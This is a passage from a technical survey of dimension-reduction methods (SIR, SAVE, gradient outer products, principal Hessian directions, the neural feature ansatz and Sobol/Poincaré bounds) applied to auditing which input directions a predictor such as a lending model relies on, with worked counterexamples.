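Sliced inverse regression (SIR) is valid only if, in every slice, the inputs average zero along the directions the predictor ignores. Let f(x) = g(Aᵀx) with standardised inputs, and let w be perpendicular to the columns of A. Because the output depends only on Aᵀx, the slice mean along w is an average of E[wᵀx | Aᵀx] over the slice. The linearity condition requires E[x | Aᵀx] to be a linear function of Aᵀx. Since wᵀx has mean zero and is uncorrelated with Aᵀx, E[wᵀx | Aᵀx] must then be zero, and so must the slice mean along w.

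A distribution is elliptical if its density is constant on concentric ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions. Standardising turns the ellipses into circles. With two inputs and one used direction a, the inputs that share a value of aᵀx lie on a line perpendicular to a. Reflecting the plane across the axis along a reverses each of these lines and maps every circle onto itself. Each point on a line therefore has a mirror image with the same density, so the average position along the line, measured from that axis, is zero.

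This argument works for any direction a, which matters because the auditor doesn't know a in advance. *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2014) also cites the converse, that linear conditional means characterise the elliptical distributions.

### SAVE compares spreads instead of means

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg proposed in 1991, uses the same slices. It computes the covariance matrix Σᵣ of the standardised inputs within each slice and then the eigenvectors of

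C_SAVE = Σᵣ (Nᵣ/N)(I − Σᵣ)².

The inputs have covariance I overall. Along a direction the predictor ignores, the variance should still be 1 within each slice, so that direction should contribute nothing. Squaring each slice's difference from I prevents slices with a small spread from cancelling slices with a large one.

SAVE also requires the covariance of x given Aᵀx to be the same at every value of Aᵀx. Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition because, after standardising, the position along w is independent of the position along a, but other elliptical inputs may not. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a disc of radius 2, which gives each coordinate variance 1, and let f(x) = x₁. The inputs with x₁ = t form a vertical chord, on which x₂ has variance (4 − t²)/3. This variance falls from 1.33 at the centre of the disc to zero at the edge. With very narrow slices, the SAVE matrix is diag(1,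 0.11), which wrongly indicates that f depends on x₂.

Glaws and colleagues write that every elliptical distribution satisfies both conditions, but the disc is a counterexample. Steinberger and Leeb note that, in a sense, only the Gaussian has both linear conditional means and constant conditional variances. The theorem Glaws and colleagues prove for SAVE still holds because they also assume independent inputs, and an elliptical distribution with independent coordinates is Gaussian.

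Their theorems extend both methods from noisy data to a fixed function. For suitable inputs and exact averages, the column spans of the SIR and SAVE matrices lie inside the central subspace of f, so f depends on every direction they report. The spans may be smaller than that subspace, so the methods can miss directions. In finite samples, the error in the estimated subspace shrinks like N^(−1/2), where N is the number of inputs in the smallest slice. The error is also inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue the auditor keeps and the first one dropped. Even for an exact ridge function, no sample eigenvalue is exactly zero, so a direction on which f depends only weakly is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

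### Directions that cancel out

The function f(x) = x₁ + x₂²/2 depends on two of its three standard normal inputs, and the OPG matrix recovers both. Changing the sign of x₂ does not change the output, so x₂ is distributed symmetrically about zero in every slice and its mean there is zero. SIR therefore misses x₂ no matter how large the sample is, though it finds x₁, with an eigenvalue of at least 2/3 when the slices are narrow.

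The variance of x₂ does change with the output. It is about 0.39 among inputs with an output of −1, 0.96 at an output of 1, and 3.4 at an output of 3, because large outputs often come from values of x₂ far from zero on either side. SAVE finds the missing direction by comparing these variances with 1.

For f(x) = x₁x₂ with two standard normal inputs, SIR detects neither input. Changing the sign of both inputs leaves the product unchanged, so every slice mean is (0, 0) and the SIR matrix is zero. OPG detects both. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), and since x₁² and x₂² each average 1 and x₁x₂ averages 0, the OPG matrix is the identity. SAVE also detects both inputs, because their covariance within a slice equals the average output there. A lending model would have this form if a larger existing mortgage raised the scores of applicants with above-average incomes and lowered the scores of the rest.

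Glaws and colleagues point out that moving the centre, as in (x₁ + c₁)(x₂ + c₂), breaks the symmetry and lets SIR recover the plane. This works only if c₁ and c₂ differ in size. If both are 1, swapping the two inputs leaves the output unchanged, so every slice mean lies on the line x₁ = x₂, and SIR finds only that line.

SAVE can fail too. Glaws and colleagues construct a bullseye, a function of two standard normal inputs that takes one value on a ring around the centre and another everywhere else. When the ring's radii are 1 and about 1.87, the inputs on the ring have the same average squared distance from the centre as all inputs. Both slices then have mean zero and identity covariance, so the SIR and SAVE matrices are zero. Exact gradients also miss the jumps. If narrow ramps replaced the jumps, the OPG matrix would show both inputs, while the SAVE matrix would stay close to zero.

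SAVE generally recovers everything SIR does. According to Glaws and colleagues, it recovers the whole central subspace if either the mean or the variance of the inputs changes with the output along every direction the predictor uses, whereas SIR needs the mean to change. SAVE also needs more data, because estimating a covariance matrix takes more inputs per slice than estimating a mean, and it often performs worse than SIR on small samples.

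In their numerical tests with ten normal inputs and the function (bᵀx)², all of SIR's eigenvalues were close to zero, while SAVE had one large eigenvalue and recovered b. They also tested xᵀBBᵀx + bᵀx, where B has two columns and b lies outside their span, so the central subspace has three dimensions. Both methods showed a clear gap after the third eigenvalue, and their subspace errors fell at the predicted N^(−1/2) rate. SIR can find all three directions only if b is not perpendicular to the columns of B. In x₁ + x₂²/2, the linear and squared parts are perpendicular, which is why SIR misses the x₂ direction.

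The last test was a formula from physics for the magnetic field that a conducting fluid induces as it flows between two plates. The field depends on five inputs, including viscosity and pressure gradient, but only through two combinations of their logarithms. Both methods found large gaps after the first and second eigenvalues. The first combination explained most of the variation, and the second added a slight curvature.

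### Directions that the model does not use

Non-elliptical inputs cause the opposite error, in which the method reports a direction that the model ignores. Suppose two independent inputs are each uniform between −√3 and √3, so they are standardised, and f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂. The model ignores the direction w = (2, −1)/√5. Inputs with the same output lie on a segment parallel to w, which the edges of the square cut unevenly. Near the largest output, the segment shrinks towards the corner (√3, √3), where the position along w is 0.77 instead of zero.

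With very narrow slices, the SIR matrix has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 2)/√5 and 1/16 along w. With ten slices, the eigenvalue along w is about 0.05. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, random error alone would give an irrelevant direction an eigenvalue of about 0.009, so w would probably be wrongly judged relevant in a significance test. A larger sample makes this mistake more likely, because the random error shrinks while the bias remains. The OPG matrix has no component along w, because the gradient is (1, 2) at every input.

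Curved relations between columns can do far more damage. Let f(x) = x₁ with x₁ standard normal, and let the model ignore a column

x₂ = 0.8(x₁² − 1)/√2 + 0.6e,

where e is independent standard normal noise. This column tends to be high at both extremes of x₁. It has variance 1 and no correlation with x₁, so standardising does not change it. But its average differs strongly between slices, and SIR gives it an eigenvalue of 0.64. If x₂ were an applicant's age, the audit would report heavy reliance on a protected attribute that the model never touches.

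Having many inputs helps somewhat. *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) cites an argument by Peter Hall and Ker-Chau Li that the linearity condition then holds approximately. Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, proves a corresponding result for constant conditional variance, and Steinberger and Leeb extend both results to several directions at once. These results cover most directions, but a typical direction mixes many columns, so they may not apply to a model that relies on only two. Adding a thousand independent uniform columns to the square would leave the eigenvalue of 1/16 unchanged.

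*The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* also lists some remedies. An analyst can design the inputs to have a roughly elliptical distribution, transform them towards normality, or reweight the sample. An auditor who can submit inputs can draw them from a Gaussian, though the result then holds only for that distribution. An auditor with only a file of past decisions has to transform or reweight.

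### Principal Hessian directions

Principal Hessian directions, which Ker-Chau Li published a year after SIR, use second derivatives without computing any. For standard normal inputs, applying Stein's lemma twice gives

E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = E[∇²f(x)],

where ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The auditor averages the left side over the sample and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

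For x₁ + x₂²/2, the average Hessian is diag(0, 1, 0), so the method finds x₂ and misses x₁, the reverse of SIR. For x₁x₂, the average Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the method recovers both directions. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) states that the method finds the whole subspace the function depends on if the average Hessian, restricted to that subspace, is non-singular. Its example of a failure is z³ − 3z, whose first and second derivatives both average zero. SIR does find this direction, because every output above 2 comes from a z above 2.

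The inputs must be normal or, according to *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency* (2014), satisfy the linearity condition and have constant conditional variance. SAVE has the same requirements.

Bruna and Hsu also describe a case that suits yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the model approves an applicant exactly when the combinations of inputs it uses fall inside a bounded convex region that is symmetric about the centre. If the inputs are standard normal, their variance among approved applicants is below 1 along every direction the model uses and stays at 1 along the others. The method therefore recovers the whole subspace from approvals and refusals, where SIR would find nothing. It does not detect the bullseye pattern, because a ring is not convex.

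### Many inputs and many directions

Sampling error grows with the number of input variables even when the model has no noise. Suppose f increases along a single direction, the m input variables are independent standard normals, and the auditor divides N samples into two slices. The slice mean has a component of 0.80 along the true direction and a random error of about 1/√N along each of the others. These errors have a combined length of about √(m/N), so the tangent of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about √(m/N)/0.80. The angle is about 7 degrees with 100 samples per input variable, 22 degrees with ten, and 51 degrees with one.

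Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, prove the general version, that under technical conditions SIR's error vanishes if and only if m/N tends to zero. In simulations with the response x₁ plus noise, they held m/N fixed at values from 0.1 to 4 and increased m. The average angle settled at a positive value each time. *On the optimality of sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2017) shows that, when the number of directions and the signal strength are bounded, no estimator can improve on SIR's error rate without further assumptions.

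If there are more columns than sampled inputs, the analyst has to assume sparsity, meaning that only a few columns matter. Lin and colleagues rank the columns by how much their slice means vary, keep the top ones, and run SIR on those. This suits a model that uses a few columns, but it could discard a proxy spread thinly over hundreds of them, since no single column would rank high.

SIR also struggles when the predictor depends on many directions. Huang, Tian and Lin (2023), in *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression*, investigate why SIR often fails in practice with more than four directions, although in theory it works with any fixed number. They draw f at random from a family of smooth functions and prove that, with high probability, the smallest relevant eigenvalue λ shrinks exponentially as the number of directions d grows. When λ is small, any estimator that uses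 random input–output pairs has a worst-case error of at least order dm/(Nλ). The required sample therefore typically grows exponentially with d. Huang and colleagues argue that the same bound applies to SAVE. An auditor who has gradients is not limited by this bound, since gradients provide additional information.

It is also unclear how often means and variances both fail. Glaws and colleagues suggest that their counterexamples may be pathological, but add that settling this requires a mathematical description of a typical problem. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) supply part of such a description for Gaussian inputs. Their procedure finds the lowest order of moment that varies with the output, where means have order one and covariances order two. It extracts the directions that moment reveals, treats them as part of the output, and repeats. If the highest order needed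 is k, a sample size that grows as m^(k/2), or as m if that is larger, is enough. They also prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot do better.

The sign of a product of r inputs requires order r. With three inputs, the positive and negative slices both have mean zero and identity covariance, so SIR and SAVE find nothing. With four inputs among a thousand columns, the required sample size is on the order of a million. Polynomials never require more than order two, and neither do continuous piecewise linear functions, which include networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Damian and colleagues also show that order two is enough for almost every linear remixing of the used inputs, so a slight remixing usually removes an exact failure.

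This guarantee is useful for auditing ReLU networks, but it applies to the repeated procedure rather than to a single run of SAVE. The required sample size also includes a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of directions the network uses. A function close to an exact failure case has eigenvalues close to zero, which a realistic sample may not detect.

### Choosing between the methods

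An auditor with gradients can start with the OPG matrix, which requires the weakest assumptions about the input distribution. Running SIR or SAVE on the same sample can still help, because those methods detect reliance that acts through jumps in the predictor's output. An auditor with only input–output pairs should first check whether the inputs are roughly Gaussian, then run both SIR and SAVE.

| Method | Access needed | Assumptions | What it can miss | What it can wrongly report |
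|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPG | Gradients, or two nearby queries per column for each input | No jumps in f, convex support | Directions that act only through jumps or across gaps in the inputs | Nothing, if the gradients are exact |
| SIR | One output per input; grades are enough | Linearity condition (elliptical inputs) | Directions along which the slice means do not vary; all but R − 1 directions with R slices | Ignored directions, if the inputs are not elliptical |
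| SAVE | One output per input, with more inputs per slice | Linearity and constant covariance (Gaussian inputs) | Directions along which neither the mean nor the variance changes with the output | Ignored directions, if the inputs are not Gaussian |
| Principal Hessian directions | One numerical or yes-or-no output per input | Same as SAVE | Directions along which the second derivatives average zero | Ignored directions, if the inputs are not Gaussian |

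## Do a trained model's gradients describe the model or the data it learned from?

The OPG matrix of a fitted predictor f describes f exactly, apart from sampling error in the audit inputs. It describes the regression function μ only as far as f has learned μ, since f can miss a direction that the data support or depend on one because it fitted noise.

Accurate predictions do not rule out such mismatches. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, where x₁ is uniform between −π and π:

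μ(x) = x₂ + cos(k²x₁)/k and f(x) = x₂.

With k = 10, the predictor is never off by more than 0.1, but it misses a steep ripple. The slope of μ along x₁ is −10 sin(100x₁), with a mean square of 50, so the OPG matrix of μ is diag(50, 1) and that of f is diag(0, 1). Increasing k reduces the prediction error but widens the gap between the matrices. If the model has a tiny spurious ripple instead, its OPG matrix can be dominated by x₁ even though the data show no dependence on x₁. Matching matrices don't guarantee good predictions either, because adding 1,000 to every output leaves the gradients unchanged.

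### Finding the subspace before the predictions are good

For one kind of model, there is a precise account of what the gradients reveal about the data. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, study kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the n training inputs,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ).

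The kernel K is a fixed function of the inner product of two input vectors. Fitting sets the weights αᵢ by balancing squared error against a penalty on complicated functions. Each of the m inputs (d in the paper) is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The response is μ(x) plus independent noise, where μ is a polynomial in r linear combinations of the inputs.

Since xᵢ² = 1 for such inputs, μ is a sum of products of distinct coordinates. The degree of a product is the number of coordinates in it, so μ splits into components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on.

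The sample size determines which components the model learns. Let n = m^(p+δ), where p is a whole number and δ lies between 0 and 1. There are about m^p/p! products of degree p, fewer than the number of samples, but for large m the products of degree p + 1 outnumber the samples. Leaving constants aside, kernel ridge regression multiplies the degree-k component of μ by

1/(1 + m^(k−p−δ)).

With 100 inputs and 100,000 samples, p is 2 and δ is 0.5, so the factor is 0.91 at degree 2 and 0.09 at degree 3. As m grows, the factors approach 1 up to degree p and 0 above it, so the model keeps the low-degree part of μ and loses the rest. This happens even with a tiny penalty, because the high-degree part of the kernel also acts as a penalty.

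Zhu and colleagues prove that, under a subspace condition discussed below, the OPG matrix of the fitted model approaches the OPG matrix of this low-degree part. If the components of degree at most p contain every relevant direction, the r leading eigenvectors of the model's matrix recover the central subspace. Even then, the model's predictions remain poor if the components above degree p make up much of μ.

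The accuracy of the recovered subspace depends on its weakest direction. The sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at most four times the error in the matrix, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the low-degree part within the central subspace. If the error is 0.05 and that eigenvalue is 1, the angle is at most about 12 degrees. If the eigenvalue is 0.2, the bound on the sine is 1, which holds for any angle.

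One of their test functions depends on a single direction u. With z = uᵀx, it is

μ(x) = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

When u is spread over many inputs, z is close to standard normal, the two terms have equal variance, and the second belongs almost entirely to degree 4. With 100 inputs, somewhere between 100 and 10,000 samples should be enough to find u from the linear term, while predicting the other half of the variance takes on the order of 100 million. In simulations with 100 inputs, Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the angle between the estimated and true directions became small while the test error was still relatively large.

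### A direction that appears only at degree 3

Suppose instead that the low-degree part leaves out a direction. Let u₁ and u₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, each spread evenly over 100 inputs, and let z₁ = u₁ᵀx and z₂ = u₂ᵀx. Take

μ(x) = z₁ + (z₂³ − 3z₂)/√6.

Both terms have variance close to 1. Subtracting 3z₂ matters because z₂³ alone is correlated with z₂ and would therefore reveal u₂ at degree 1. The mean squared slope is 1 along u₁ and 3 along u₂, so u₂ is the stronger direction in the data by this measure. The table gives the values that the theorem implies for large m, with the sample sizes calculated for m = 100.

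| Training samples | Highest degree learned | Model's eigenvalue along u₁ | Model's eigenvalue along u₂ | Variance of μ left unpredicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Half |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 1 | 0 | Half |
| 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 1 | 3 | Almost none |

An auditor would find one direction in a model trained on 5,000 records and one in a model trained on 500,000. Both findings are right about the model, but the data support two directions. With real sample sizes the change is gradual. At 100,000 samples the model contains about 9% of the cubic term, which gives u₂ an eigenvalue of about 0.025, far too small to distinguish from the errors the theorem allows.

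In this setting, a direction with a large eigenvalue is evidence about the data even if the model predicts badly, but a missing direction is evidence only about the model. If a lender retrains the same kind of model on ten times as many records, it needs a new audit because the new model may use a direction that the old one did not.

Neural networks need not learn directions on the same schedule as the kernel model, because their internal representation changes during training while the kernel stays fixed. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes that each layer has a similar bias toward low degrees. It derives that, when initial weights are small, a layer responds mainly to E[yZ] and E[yZZᵀ], where y is the label and Z is the output of the layer below. If Z is replaced by the raw inputs, the first is Brillinger's average, and the second is essentially the matrix used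 in principal Hessian directions. The theory assumes that higher-order terms stay small. Because degree is measured relative to the layer below, a deep network might learn a high-degree direction in steps, and with fewer samples than the kernel model needs.

### When the direction is a single column

The condition on the subspace concerns how evenly it spreads over the input columns, which its coherence measures. For an r-dimensional subspace and m columns, coherence is m/r times the largest squared length that any coordinate unit vector has after projection onto the subspace. For a single unit-length direction, this is m times its largest squared entry. With 100 columns, a direction whose entries are all ±0.1 has coherence 1, the minimum, while a direction along one protected column has coherence 100. Any subspace that contains a coordinate axis has the largest possible coherence, m/r.

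The recovery result requires the coherence to grow more slowly than m^(1/2+δ/4), and therefore more slowly than m^(3/4). With r fixed, the coherence of a protected column grows in proportion to m, so it always violates this condition. The error bound includes the squared coherence times m^(−1−δ/2). For a protected column, this term grows like m^(1−δ/2), so the bound is uninformative in the case an auditor is most likely to ask about.

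The difficulty comes from multiplying a coordinate by itself. Let z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and μ(x) = z². Because x₁² and x₂² equal 1, μ(x) also equals 1 + x₁x₂. The gradient of 1 + x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), which points along (1, 1) for some inputs and along (1, −1) for others, so the OPG matrix has two directions although μ depends only on the sum. When z spreads over many columns, the squared coordinates make up a small share of z², and little of the matrix lies outside the central subspace.

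An appendix by Zhu and colleagues contains a more general bound that measures this leakage directly instead of using coherence. Suppose μ uses a few columns just as they are, for example

μ(x) = x₁ + x₂x₃x₄.

The slope along every other column is exactly zero, so the leakage terms are zero and the remaining error is about m^(−δ/2) + m^(−(1−δ)/2), which vanishes as m grows. The model's OPG matrix can then identify single columns, although the main theorem does not cover them. A target that combines a protected column with a direction spread over many others also violates the coherence condition, and its leakage would need to be calculated separately.

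The degree a model has learned still affects which single columns appear in its OPG matrix. In this example, the matrix of the degree-1 part shows only x₁, while at degree 3 all four columns have a mean squared slope of 1. If x₂ records sex and affects default only in combination with x₃ and x₄, a kernel model with 100 columns hardly uses x₂ until the training set exceeds about a million records.

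Xia's theory for estimating directions from data excluded 0/1 columns, but every column here is binary. For a sum of products of distinct coordinates, the slope along a column is half the change in output when that column switches from −1 to 1, which an auditor would want to know. But the proofs assume that the columns are independent, and the columns of a real credit file are not.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated sparse directions that used about four of 100 columns, which their coherence condition does not allow. More samples again improved the estimated subspace, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary. They did not simulate a direction that used only one column.

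### Reading the weights instead

An auditor who has a neural network's weights may not need gradients to find directions the network ignores. A plain network depends on its input x only through W₁x, where W₁ is the weight matrix of its first layer, so it ignores any direction v with W₁v = 0.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose a much stronger relation, the neural feature ansatz, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. They conjecture that in a trained network W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to the OPG matrix over the training inputs, and that the same holds for each later layer with respect to that layer's own inputs. Later versions allow a power α of the OPG matrix, often 1/2. If the relation held, an auditor could see which directions the network uses most from a single matrix product, W₁ᵀW₁.

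They trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. It was above 0.97 for the first layer in four tests on face images, where they also looked for spurious features.

The conditions of the tabular experiment favoured the ansatz. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and, before forming W₁ᵀW₁, subtracted the initial weights, which an auditor usually doesn't have. A correlation over the whole matrix can also hide an error in the entries for one input. The tasks averaged about 29 inputs, and in a 29-by-29 matrix one input affects only 57 of the 841 entries.

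Nor can the relation hold for every audit, because the OPG matrix changes with the audit distribution and the weights do not.

### Where the ansatz holds and where it fails

For linear networks the relation is a theorem. Such a network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn. Tansley and colleagues assume that training follows an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent and starts from balanced weights, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ and likewise for each later pair of layers. Training then preserves the balance. With two layers, the OPG matrix is

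M = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

Each additional layer multiplies M by another factor of W₁ᵀW₁, so W₁ᵀW₁ = M^(1/L) for a network with L layers. Weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights, removes any initial imbalance between them exponentially fast, so the relation still holds in the limit.

Because of the exponent, an eigenvalue ratio of 10,000 in M corresponds to a ratio of only 10 in W₁ᵀW₁ for a four-layer network. Weak directions therefore look far stronger relative to strong ones in the weights than in the gradients. An audit of a linear network needs neither matrix, because the network's gradient is the same at every input and, for a single output, is the list of coefficients.

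A cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two matrices isn't strong evidence that the weights and gradients reflect the same learned structure, because an untrained network can score that high. In one five-layer example, Tansley and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.915 before training and 1.000 after.

With nonlinear units the relation can fail even if the network fits the data perfectly. Their counterexample is

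f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0),

with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. A network with two ReLU units computes this exactly with W₁ equal to the identity. Each slope is 1 half the time, and both are 1 a quarter of the time, so the OPG matrix has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2). Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. No positive power makes them equal, so no power of the matrix is proportional to the identity. If one adds a third unit that receives x₁ + x₂ but has an outgoing weight of zero, W₁ᵀW₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the ansatz holds exactly. The function has not changed.

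The same freedom could mislead an auditor in either direction. Adding a unit that takes a protected column as input but has an outgoing weight of zero makes the column appear in W₁ᵀW₁, although the model's output doesn't depend on it. Conversely, a developer can divide a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiply its outgoing weights by 1,000, which keeps every output the same but reduces the unit's contribution to W₁ᵀW₁ by a factor of a million. Neither change affects the OPG matrix.

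The weights seem to capture the subspace more reliably than the relative strength of directions within it. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks of two to five layers, with weight decay, on a function of 20 inputs that varied along five directions. The singular values of W₁ reflected that structure at every depth, and more accurately with 8,192 training points than with 2,048.

### What the weights record at the end of training

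Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an equation that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. Let hᵢ be the vector that a layer receives for training example i, let gᵢ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ, and let λ > 0 be the strength of the weight decay. At convergence, the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to the layer's weight matrix W is zero. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

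WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ.

The right-hand side contains gradients of the loss, whereas the OPG matrix contains gradients of the output. Computing it requires the labelled training data, the loss function and the value of λ, so it cannot replace an audit of the model's behaviour. The equation applies only at the end of training. For five-layer networks on standard image datasets, its two sides generally agreed better than those of the ansatz, but the agreement was poor for most of training and rose sharply near the end.

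Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed data on which the weights and the OPG matrix point to different inputs. The target is

μ(x) = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

In one experiment, all but one in 100,000 inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest had each coordinate drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. After a two-layer network with squared activations had converged on this data, W₁ᵀW₁ had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the matrix in the paper's theorem and below 0.068 with the outer-product-of-gradients (OPG) matrix.

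At the common input, the target's gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the OPG matrix over the training distribution mainly reflects x₁ and x₂. The weights mainly reflect x₃ and x₄, because the network needs larger weights to represent the larger coefficient. Suppose x₃ is a protected attribute. Changing it has no effect on the common applicant's score, because x₄ is zero, but each unit of x₃ moves the score by 2 for a rare applicant with x₄ = 2. Over the training distribution, the mean squared slope is about 0.00002 along x₃ and 0.0004 along x₁. If the auditor instead draws all four coordinates at random from 0, 1 and 2, it is 1.67 along x₃ and 0.0007 along x₁.

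Here the weights indicate a dependence that barely appears in gradients at typical inputs. Large first-layer weights on a protected column don't prove that the model uses the column, but they are a good reason to repeat the OPG calculation on a wider audit distribution.

### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also turned the ansatz into a training method, the recursive feature machine, which later researchers have used to monitor and steer language models. The method fits a kernel model, computes the model's OPG matrix, stretches the inputs along the directions with large eigenvalues, and fits the kernel model again, usually for a few rounds. In a comparison by Boix-Adsera and colleagues on 120 tabular datasets, it raised a kernel model's average test accuracy from 83.71% to 85.10%. It does not stretch the inputs along a direction that the first fit missed, so early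 reliance on an easily learned feature can reinforce itself. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where both the model and the target are linear and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. With unlimited data, the first update finds the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights of the directions within it. With n samples, the learned matrix stays within order √(m/n) of the unlimited-data matrix in every round, even though the method reuses the same data each time. When the inputs are correlated, the directions can rotate from round to round, and the guarantee does not directly carry over. For nonlinear models, the paper cites *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025), which proves guarantees for a related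 method that uses fresh samples in each round.

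## When does a small gradient mean that a direction hardly matters?

If the slope along a direction is zero at every audit input, the predictor f does not depend on that direction, provided that f has no jumps and the inputs fill a convex region. Trained models rarely give exact zeros. An auditor is more likely to find a mean squared slope of 0.001 along a protected column, and must then judge whether the column can still change the scores much. A small mean squared slope guarantees a small effect on average if the column's values are roughly normal, but not if the column takes only two values.

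### From slopes to a share of the variance

A common measure of an input's effect that doesn't involve slopes is the total Sobol index. Suppose the inputs are independent. Take a record x, redraw its i-th input from that input's distribution, keep the rest, and call the result x′. The index is

Tᵢ = E[(f(x′) − f(x))²] / (2 Var f(x)).

The 2 is there because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Tᵢ is the average variance of the output when only xᵢ varies, as a share of the total variance. It includes any effect xᵢ has in combination with other inputs. With standard normal inputs, each index is 1/2 for x₁ + x₂ and 1 for x₁x₂, where all the variance comes from the interaction. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) suggests 5% as a possible cutoff below which an analyst may treat an input as unimportant.

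A Poincaré inequality connects this index to slopes. The distribution of a variable X satisfies one with constant C if

Var g(X) ≤ C E[g′(X)²]

for every smooth function g. Choosing g(x) = x shows that C can't be smaller than the variance of X. For a normal distribution it equals the variance, so C = 1 after standardising.

To apply this to a predictor, hold every input except xᵢ fixed. Then f is a function of xᵢ alone, and its variance is at most C times its mean squared slope. Averaging both sides over the other inputs gives Tᵢ Var f(x) on the left and C times Mᵢᵢ on the right, where Mᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the OPG matrix. Hence

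Tᵢ ≤ C Mᵢᵢ / Var f(x).

Engineers call Mᵢᵢ a derivative-based global sensitivity measure, and use the bound to screen out unimportant inputs of expensive simulations.

For f(x) = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal inputs, C is 1, both mean squared slopes are 1 and the output variance is 2, so the bound is 1/2, which equals each input's index. For x₁ + x₂²/2, the mean squared slopes are still 1 but the output variance is 3/2, so the bound is 2/3 for each input. The indices are 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, so the bound is exact for the linear term and double the index for the squared one.

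Rescaling an input nonlinearly can make the bound useless. Roustant and colleagues take x₁ + x₂ with normal inputs and rewrite it as a function of each input's percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The indices are still 1/2, but the mean squared slopes become infinite, because tiny changes in percentile near 0 and 1 correspond to large changes in the original input.

Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, tighten the bound by weighting slopes differently at different input values. For example, if f(x) = x and x is uniform between −1 and 1, the output variance is 0.333 and the ordinary inequality bounds it by 0.405. If the squared slope at x has weight 1 − x², the constant is 1/2 and the bound equals the variance. Weights also help with heavy-tailed inputs, such as Cauchy ones, which have no finite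 C in the unweighted inequality. Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, extends the method to some kinds of correlated inputs, provided they form independent blocks.

### Directions and subspaces

If the inputs are independent standard normals, the component of x along any unit vector v is also standard normal and is independent of the perpendicular component. The same argument therefore works for any direction, and redrawing the component along v accounts for at most a fraction vᵀMv / Var f(x) of the output variance.

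Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, prove a version for several directions at once. Suppose an auditor keeps the k leading eigenvectors of M and predicts the output as well as possible from those k components alone. For standard normal inputs, the mean squared error of that prediction is at most

λₖ₊₁ + … + λₘ,

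the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. If the output variance is 0.8 and the discarded eigenvalues add up to 0.016, the discarded directions account for at most 2% of the variance. For correlated normal inputs, the same result holds once the auditor has standardised them. The guarantee works in one direction only. A large sum does not show that the discarded directions matter.

Other input distributions need more care, because the Poincaré inequality must hold for the discarded components at each fixed value of the kept ones. Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2019), in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*, point out that earlier theory overlooked this. In their example, two independent inputs have exponential distributions with mean 1. The auditor keeps y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and discards z = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. At a fixed y, z is uniform between −y and y, so its Poincaré constant is the squared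 width of that interval divided by π², or 4y²/π². Since y has no upper limit, no single constant works for every y, even though each input satisfies a Poincaré inequality.

Teixeira Parente and colleagues give a weaker bound for such inputs, which raises the eigenvalue sum to a power below 1. With a power of 1/2, a sum of 0.0001 becomes 0.01. The constant multiplying it can also be large, so the bound may be of little use for an audit.

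### Inputs that fall into groups

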